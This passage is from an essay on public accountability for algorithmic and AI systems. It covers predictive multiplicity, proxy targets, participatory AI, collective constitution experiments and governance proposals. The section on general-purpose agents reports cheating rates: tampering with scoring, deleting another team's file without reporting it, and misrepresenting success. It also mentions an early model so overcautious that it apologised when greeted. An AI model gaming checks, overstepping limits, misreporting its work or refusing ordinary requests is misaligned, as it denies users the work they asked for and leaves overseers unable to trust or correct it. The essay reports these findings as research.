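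Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, searched for the worst case in ProPublica's COMPAS data. They found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave over 17% of people a different prediction. Choosing among all the models this close to the best could change the prediction for 44% of people. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* argues that the overlap between models' predictions matters more than the number of good models, and that the problem may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests. It recommends sampling from the good models and measuring how often they agree. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found fewer conflicting predictions when a more flexible type of model also improved accuracy, as expected from the formula above.

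The amount of arbitrariness therefore varies between systems, and operators can measure it. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes that developers measure it for each person, so that they can identify and report the people for whom equally good models give conflicting predictions. At present, those people are unlikely to find out. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) recounts that Emily Black and colleagues say such conflicts create a "crisis of justifiability", because someone refused a loan can reasonably object that an equally accurate model would have approved it.

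### How much the choice of algorithm matters

This evidence complicates Kasy's view that the public should concentrate on objectives. He argues that democratic debate needs to cover the objective, the possible actions, perhaps the data, and how well the algorithm performs, and that the algorithm's implementation and mechanics are "secondary". Research on language models gives him some support. OpenAI researchers found that details of a network's design, such as its depth and width, made little difference compared with its size and the amount of data. Kasy adds that, whatever type of model developers use, the data available relative to the difficulty of the problem limit what machine learning can achieve.

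All of this concerns average performance, and is consistent with A and B being different models with the same data, objective and accuracy. But Kasy's own welfare formula adds up what happens to each person, and by that standard switching from A to B makes 30 people better off and 30 worse off. He therefore cannot treat the switch as unimportant merely because the average stays the same.

Kasy could reply that people who care about the balance between families and pensioners should write it into the objective. That is a good answer when the disagreement follows a pattern, although the assembly may not think of the issue until somebody shows it both lists. Kasy's view is stronger when the disputed households have nothing obvious in common, because the public then has little to debate. Those households can still complain that luck decided their case and that nobody told them. Kasy therefore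 seems right to put the objective first, but the choice among equally good models still needs a rule.

### A good score and a missed purpose

After training, the contractor compares several versions of the system and keeps the one with the best results. Suppose the agency judges the scheme by the share of helped households that avoid eviction in the following year. One version favours households deep in arrears, and another those slightly behind with the rent.

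| | Deep in arrears | Slightly behind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of eviction without help | 60% | 10% |
| Risk of eviction with help | 40% | 5% |
| Helped households that avoid eviction | 60% | 95% |
| Evictions prevented per 100 places | 20 | 5 |

The second version does far better on the agency's measure but prevents a quarter as many evictions. The official aim would still be to help those most in need.

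Kasy connects such failures to the economics of incentive pay. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest, as when teachers whose pay depends on test results teach to the test. An optimising program also ignores consequences that nobody measures, and Kasy argues that the problem gets worse as the program gets better at optimising. He doubts that having a program infer people's goals from their behaviour would help, because it could only change the weights on things that somebody had measured. He thinks we may have to do without powerful optimisation in some settings.

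That is hard to reconcile with his complaint that critics of AI too often look for a malfunction. Here the assembly chose the aim, and neither the agency nor the contractor wanted anything different, yet the scheme would still disappoint everyone who voted for it.

The clearest current measurements of this gap concern general-purpose agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by running programs and changing files. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its point, and crossing a boundary. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other extreme, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports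 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal notes that the company pays for the public tests itself. Small differences in the ranking mean little. The 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too wide to be noise. The test gave the models the same scenarios, so whether an agent does what its user meant depends heavily on how its developer trained it, and the user has no say in that training.

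These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday work. Zhang's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. Instructions also affect how often agents cheat. In the experiments in Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

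The contractor's model receives recorded facts about a household and returns a score, so it cannot delete a file, alter a test or write a misleading report. It can miss the purpose only through patterns in the data. If one office logs every enquiry as a loan application, the model will learn to favour that office's area. Most other ways of meeting the measure but missing the purpose depend on people, such as managers who pick a flattering success measure. We therefore can't infer from Gray Swan's figures how often scoring systems meet the measure but miss the purpose.

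They would matter more if the agency let an agent contact households and close their cases, or if the contractor had an agent write the training program. An agent that had to reach 92% accuracy could do so by letting the test cases leak into the training data, and the agency would then see a high accuracy figure even though the model was poor.

### What accountable optimisation would require

For the assembly's authority to extend to the households that get help, the agency needs to publish a record of the choices that turned the aim into a system. The record should list the targets staff considered, why they rejected the others, whom the chosen target leaves out and who made the decision. For the emergency loans, it might read: "We have no measure of need. We used loan applications because we hold them for every household. This will miss people who do not apply." Pamuk demands that officials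 justify the metric and the success of training, which covers part of this but not necessarily the rejected targets or the other models that would have done equally well. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) points to two useful tests from social science. Validity is whether a measure captures what people meant by it, and reliability is whether measuring again would give the same result.

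Developers make hundreds of small choices, and a record of them all would make the important ones hard to find. The agency could instead compare the list of households before and after each change, and report any change that gives more than, say, five of the 100 places to different households. The reports would include some changes that sound purely technical and omit some that sound political.

The agency must also test the results against the aim the assembly voted for, because a test against loan applications would repeat any mistake in the target. Each year, independent caseworkers could visit 200 of the 1,000 households at random and judge their need by a description the assembly had approved, without knowing the model's scores. If they found 20 households in serious need and the model had picked only six of them, the public would learn that the system was missing about 70% of the people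 it was for. This figure would be rough, because the sample is small and caseworkers will sometimes disagree about need. The agency should publish the overall result but keep the individual findings from the contractor, just as Gray Swan keeps its test tasks private so that they stay out of training data. Otherwise, the next model may do well only on the households in the test.

If the models are equally good, the agency could give places to the 70 households on both lists and draw lots for the remaining 30 places among the 60 households on only one. Half of those 60 will apply for a loan, so the lottery would reach 15 applicants on average. With the 45 on both lists, that makes 60, the same as either model alone, so the lottery loses no accuracy. It also gives every household on only one list an equal chance. Caseworkers could instead visit those households and might do better, though the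 doctors in the health-care case did little to correct the model they worked with. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* found that combining several models, and making no prediction where they conflict, reduced arbitrariness and improved accuracy. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* offers another method, which reduces disagreement but loses some accuracy. But if the choice for the disputed places is between families and pensioners, the agency should take the question back to the assembly before using any of these methods.

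Finally, there has to be a way to reopen the objective when it is not working. Passi and Barocas quote an earlier warning that teams make many of these decisions early and quickly, and "only rarely" revisit them with a critical eye. The agency could commit in advance to a review if the yearly visits show that the system misses more than half of the households in serious need, if the contractor wants a new target, or if a new form changes who applies for loans. Tests before launch are not enough, as Amsterdam discovered when the bias in its welfare model reversed in the live pilot. The review should go to the assembly or the elected council, because a contractor with a poor result will probably look for another proxy and may not ask whether the scheme should measure something else.

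An experiment could show how much control the public gains by choosing an aim. Researchers would give ten independent teams the same vote result, records and budget, and ask each to choose a target and train several equally accurate models. If each team's models picked nearly the same households but the picks differed between teams, Kasy's emphasis on the objective would be right, and public control over the target would largely determine which households were picked. If models from the same team differed almost as much as models from different teams, control over the target would leave much of the selection undecided. The assembly's members could then read anonymous descriptions of the households on each list and say which list came closest to what they had meant. If they could not agree, "those most in need" was too vague to guide any of the teams, and the assembly would have to vote on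 something more specific.

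## Whether public input binds agencies and companies

The assembly could vote again, this time on a precise definition of need, and the benefits agency could still keep its old target. If the agency is free to do that, a good voting rule and a faithful model are of no use to the members.

Scholars usually grade public participation by how much power it gives people. Four grades are enough to describe a panel of claimants that discusses an agency's threshold for checking claims.

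| The panel is | What happens to the threshold |
|---|---|
| informed | The agency sets it and tells the panel |
| consulted | The agency hears the panel's views and may ignore them |
| deciding with others | The threshold changes only if the agency and the panel both agree |
| deciding alone | The panel sets it and the agency must apply it |

The easiest way to judge how binding public input was in a real case is to find a disagreement and see whose position prevailed. Amsterdam ran the Smart Check pilot over its Participation Council's objection, so the council was only consulted. The Snohomish assembly could only make recommendations. The American organ network let public answers influence the lung allocation weights, but its board kept the final say and later changed the weights in an emergency procedure.

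The grades leave out what people get to decide. A panel that fully controls the wording of the agency's letters may matter less than one the agency only consults about whether to score claimants at all.

### How much participants decide

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) applied a similar scale to real projects. Their scale runs from consulting people to letting them own the project. They examined 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory AI and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. Most projects consulted people about particular details of a system but did not let them make the main design decisions.

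The researchers Delgado and colleagues interviewed often wanted to hand over more power but lacked the time or money. Some used other people or algorithms as stand-ins for the people affected. These stand-ins can supply opinions but can't withhold consent on anyone's behalf. Delgado and colleagues also report that critics call a process "pseudo-participation" when people only choose among options that somebody else has fixed.

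This describes published research in 2023. Researchers who call their work participatory are probably more willing to share power than most developers, so people may well have had less power in projects elsewhere.

More recent figures mostly measure how many people took part, which does not show whether they decided anything. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes a case book of over 80 public processes about AI from the previous five years, with more than 200,000 participants from over 95 countries. Davies and Tennison (2025), in *The Participatory Turn*, judged that public input had stayed "firmly on the margin" of that year's AI summit in Paris, although thousands of people had contributed to an online consultation beforehand.

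Consultation can still change policy. In 2025, more than 1,000 British pupils discussed generative AI in their classrooms, using materials commissioned by the education department. Davies (2026) says in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that these discussions led the government to change its standards for AI in schools. Davies has an interest in the claim, as an employee of Connected by Data, a campaign group that counts the project as its own. If Davies is right, the pupils influenced the policy, but they could not have insisted on the change if ministers had disagreed.

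### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

Two AI companies have published detailed accounts of asking the public how their chatbots should behave. Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, partly by Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, the "constitution", and a grader model selects which of two answers better fits a principle. Training then makes answers like the selected one more likely.

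In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to supply the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but could not match them by race. Anthropic's own account, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, adds that people could take part only if they had recently talked about generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. In pilots without this filter, people had been confused and submitted off-topic statements.

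Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having recently discussed it. The filter probably excluded many people with little interest in AI, though chatbots may affect their lives too.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 example statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's principles. The public contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicate, hateful, irrelevant and technically infeasible statements, leaving 275.

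To choose among these, the organisers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis had sorted the voters into two groups with different voting patterns, and each statement's score was

P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81. If everyone in group A but only half of group B supports a statement, it scores 0.5, however small group B is. A minority can therefore keep a statement out, which it could rarely do if the organisers simply averaged all votes.

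Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the organisers kept the 95 highest-scoring ideas from the public, which put the cut-off score at 0.723. They wanted a text of similar length because they knew training worked with one. This was a sensible precaution, but it based the cut-off on the length of the company's document rather than on a view about how much agreement is enough. After merging similar ideas, they had 75 principles, which Anthropic (2023) published beside its own.

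About half the concepts in the two texts overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. Two of the excluded statements were that AI should put the common good before individual rights, and that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Polis's two groups disagreed about them. Leaving them out did not settle the disagreement, because the chatbot will still have to answer questions on which liberty and the common good conflict. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between the principles they kept.

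The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The ratings come from people who compared the models' answers, and each has a margin of about 9 points either way. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 22 points means people prefer a model in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this gap "only just" statistically significant, while Anthropic reports no significant difference. The clearest effect was on bias. The model with the public's constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories tested, especially disability and physical appearance, though Anthropic describes the overall difference as small.

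None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed the public's principles. Anthropic also trained both models on the same prompts, which it thinks was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

The models' behaviour also depended on choices that the public did not vote on. Early versions of both models were so cautious that one answered "hey" by apologising for its harmful responses. The developers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight in the loss function, and found that this weight mattered far more than they had expected.

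The participants had considerable power over the text of an experimental constitution, though the organisers moderated, merged and reworded what they wrote. Anthropic had not committed to using the result in its product, so the participants had no power over Claude.

### A survey about OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English from 19 countries, with around a third in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts that the company had chosen, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking, but did not comment on the Spec itself.

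An OpenAI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This agreement may not be strong support for the Spec, because it partly depends on the model that did the ranking. OpenAI notes that many of the rules are open to interpretation and that the model had already learned from data about human preferences. It might therefore have ranked answers much as people do even where the written rules gave little guidance.

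Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposals, which then went through OpenAI's internal review. The company adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected some for reasons of principle or feasibility. Some proposals only clarified a rule that participants already agreed with, while others would have changed a principle. The company said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

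The reviewers had some good reasons for caution. A person might like an answer that helps with a political message without considering that a campaign could ask for a million versions, each aimed at a different voter. Participants also judged erotica without having to weigh children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. But the survey's design caused these gaps. The company could have shown participants the risks and asked again, as an assembly would. It did not check its final proposals with them either.

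### Who can change the companies' rules

OpenAI's staff still decide what goes into the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee can propose a change and that people from across the company approve the final text. It credits many changes to public feedback, from online forms to "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". Publishing the Spec also helps people tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or a policy. The public therefore falls somewhere between the first two grades of power, because it is informed about the rules and sometimes consulted but has no vote on the final text.

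Anthropic's practice seems similar. In 2023, the company said its employees had curated Claude's constitution. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team also wrote the new constitution of January 2026, with input from a few outside experts and the model itself, but not from the public. She adds that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. About 80 times as many people took part as in the constitution experiment, but they did not vote on any rules.

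Two small groups hold formal power over Anthropic's objectives. According to Fortune's October 2026 report on the company's filing to go public, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, a trust elects a majority of the board. Through a company of their own, the seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders therefore have almost no control.

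That is not necessarily bad for the wider public. Shareholders vote in proportion to what they own, and they might object to a publicly written constitution if it drove customers away. The trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, so they have less reason to put profit first, and they could choose directors who favour public control. But the public elects neither the trustees nor the founders and cannot make them follow a vote.

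### Proposals for stronger authority

The most direct way to bind a company is by law. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, proposes that the public in each jurisdiction draft an AI constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers would have to use it in training all frontier models (the most advanced general models) that operate there. AI courts and a compliance system would support the constitution. Abiri would include private companies as well as government agencies because private systems increasingly influence what people can say and find out.

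Abiri presents this as a thought experiment and assumes, among other things, that Constitutional AI works as its developers claim. That assumption matters because the researchers who ran the experiment with 1,000 Americans had no direct way to measure whether a model obeyed its constitution, and a court would need one. An auditor could tell from the benefits agency's records whether it had checked every claim with a score above 0.2, but proving that a chatbot has broken a principle about giving "balanced" information is much harder. OpenAI has released tests that cover many of the Spec's rules with a few examples each. A regulator could use similar tests but should write its own, because a company that writes both the rules and the tests is judging its own compliance.

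Another American proposal gives the public a narrower choice. Tech Policy Press's *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a council with a representative group of 100 people, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. The council would select three constitutions from a pool that includes texts by AI companies, but would not draft any. This would give people more power than a survey does, but whoever fills the pool could leave out the option most people want.

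Landemore proposes a global constitution, written in three stages. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people, then hold online discussions among participants. Next would come local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible. Finally, a global assembly could ratify or replace the earlier text. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the constitution would bind governments and companies only through reputation, with no court to enforce it. Landemore suggests that those who refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. But the constitution is supposed to restrain the same governments and companies that control the chips, so they would have to punish one another.

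A month later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, called for a global assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. This is somewhat inconsistent with the earlier plan, in which the companies would run the first consultation. The new essay is about how fast companies should develop the most powerful systems. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the pace should ease, and promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Landemore and Tang think this will not reassure a rival, because the companies would hire the evaluators and set the limits.

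They compare the situation to a "stag hunt", in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and each is tempted to leave for a hare. Suppose two companies each gain 4 if both slow down. A company that races gains 3 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gains 0. If a company thinks the other will slow down with probability q, slowing down is worth 4q on average, so it is the better choice only when

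4q ≥ 3, that is, q ≥ 0.75

Nobody has to force the companies to slow down if each is confident enough that the other will too. Evaluators could report what each company does, and an assembly could serve as a witness both trust.

But the argument depends on the payoffs. If a company could gain 5 by racing while its rival slowed down, it would race even if it trusted the rival completely, and an assembly without legal powers could not stop it. Landemore and Tang believe that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead, which might ruin everyone, including the leader, but an executive who thinks the danger is small may disagree.

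Tang's case for assemblies also rests on the limits of polls. Frazier (2026) observes in the introduction to *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Tang, that demand for regulation has surged but polls indicate only broadly which regulation people would accept. An assembly can work out the details, but someone else has to give them legal force.

Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign by research and civic groups, is trying to connect public assemblies to the United Nations. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, created by a General Assembly resolution, first met in Geneva in July 2026. The UN describes its purpose as exchanging good practice and fostering common approaches. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, calls for "docking points", places in the official process where governments would have to hear the results of public deliberation. The campaign's submission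 to the UN also asked for a public role in reviewing commitments and a record of how public input had affected the discussions. Readers of such a record could at least see when governments had ignored a recommendation. In September 2026, the campaign was still designing a toolkit for local assemblies.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Legal basis | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution (Abiri) | Developers of frontier models in one jurisdiction | A law of that jurisdiction | AI courts and a compliance system |
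| Global constitution (Landemore) | Governments and companies, morally | A declaration that no court can enforce | Other governments, companies and campaigners |
| Independent global assembly (Landemore and Tang) | AI companies and rival governments, if they trust it | None | Nobody, though evaluators would report on the companies |
| Citizens' Track (Davies) | At most, the organisers of the UN Dialogue | The Dialogue's own procedures, if governments agree | Communities, through audits and public pressure |

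Only Abiri's proposal would clearly bind anyone against their will, and it needs a legislature to act first. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that civil society should write the rules, not AI companies or the universities they fund, because people who depend on the powerful cannot write rules that restrain them. Independence may well produce better rules, but a company can ignore them unless a government adopts them or enough customers leave. This is presumably why the article also supports letting people take their data elsewhere.

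### Whether a small assembly has a mandate

An old objection to assemblies is that nobody elected their members and nobody can vote them out. The objection is more serious when an assembly has real power. Randomly selected members may resemble the population, but that doesn't mean the population has given them permission to decide for it.

Landemore accepts that a global constitution based on an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected those texts instead of discarding them. Those cases are evidence that a constitution can overcome a flawed beginning, but not that people should obey its first version. Countries also had parliaments and courts that could correct their constitutions, while a global AI constitution would have nothing similar until the later stages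 of the plan existed.

Another reply is that the people who currently decide have no mandate either. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, makes this point about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation. The reply works well against a company that claims the right to choose for everyone, but it fails against an elected legislature, which has a mandate and may have good reasons to reject an assembly's recommendations.

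The objection is much weaker if the assembly and elected politicians have different jobs. In Ireland, the assemblies' proposals on marriage and abortion took effect only after voters had approved them in referendums. For a smaller matter such as the benefits agency's threshold, a parliament could pass a law under which the assembly's choice takes effect after 60 days unless parliament votes against it. Officials could then no longer block a proposal by failing to act on it. Elected politicians could still reject the proposal, but they would have to do so publicly.

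Some tasks also need less of a mandate than others. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could review whether institutions acted legitimately after an event, or set bounds in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. Reviewing is easier to justify, since someone else would decide on any penalty. The bounds would restrict elected officials, so a legislature should approve them first.

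Even an assembly with a mandate has a practical weakness, because its members disperse when it ends. *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on lotteries and deliberation, an approach that AI companies have helped to fund, and calls for more attention to lasting publics. If the agency quietly dropped the assembly's threshold two years later, a claimants' organisation or a trade union would be more likely to notice and object than 40 former members who no longer meet. Assemblies and such organisations can work together, and a law could give the organisations the right to sue if the agency departs from the assembly's decision.

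### Feeling heard and having authority

Like many social scientists, Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief that those in power use their power rightfully. The closest evidence described earlier is mixed. Discussion made an algorithm's decision seem fairer in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, but a hypothetical right of appeal barely raised trust in AI in the research that the Max Planck Society reported. Neither result shows whether people would accept a chatbot more readily because 1,000 strangers had written its principles. The experiment with Anthropic's models did not test this either, because the raters compared answers and did not judge the company's right to set the rules.

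Arguments that participation confers legitimacy are about who is entitled to govern, which no survey can establish. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's view that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a fair procedure. They present their method as one possible step toward such a procedure, because every participant had an equal chance to speak and vote. That is a reason to think the process treated the participants fairly, but it gives the company no additional right to govern other people, and the company remained free to put the public's text aside.

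People's belief in a company's right to decide can grow even as that right weakens. If people trust a company more because it consulted them, and never learn that it rejected most of what they said, its perceived legitimacy rises but they gain no power. OpenAI names greater legitimacy as a key goal of its survey, and admits that a process with many automated parts may not provide enough of it. People would probably trust a process more if they could follow it easily, but it would be just as advisory.

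An experiment could measure how much people care whether public input is binding. Researchers would show the same chatbot rule to four randomly assigned groups and ask whether they accept it. They would tell the first group that staff wrote the rule, the second that staff consulted the public, the third that an assembly wrote it and the company could refuse it, and the fourth that the law required the company to use the assembly's text. If the second group accepted the rule as readily as the fourth, companies could win acceptance without giving up any control. The researchers should then tell the second group that the company had rejected half of the public's suggestions, and ask again.

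### Evidence that would settle the question

Whether public input binds anyone is largely a question of fact, but counting adopted recommendations would be misleading. Suppose an assembly makes 100 recommendations to an agency that already favours 70 of them and opposes 30. If the agency adopts the 70 and three of the others, it can advertise an adoption rate of 73%, although it gave way in only 10% of the disagreements. To calculate the second figure, researchers need to know what the agency intended before it heard from the public. Agencies and companies could record their preferred option in a sealed or time-stamped document before each consultation.

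Researchers could start with the 80 or so processes in the Sheffield case book. For each, they would record who set the agenda, whether participants could refuse the whole project, what the operator did when it disagreed with them, and whether the result was still in force two years later. Applying the scale from Delgado and colleagues would show whether participants have gained power since 2023 or organisers have only become better at consulting them. Interviewing participants as well as organisers would help, because the two groups may disagree about whether an outcome was a compromise or a refusal.

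A lawyer could often determine more quickly whether public input binds a particular agency or company by finding out what would happen if it refused to follow that input. For example, if the benefits agency ignored the threshold that an assembly had set, the lawyer would check whether a claimant could ask a judge to enforce it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a member of the public who helped write a principle would have to ask the company to enforce it.
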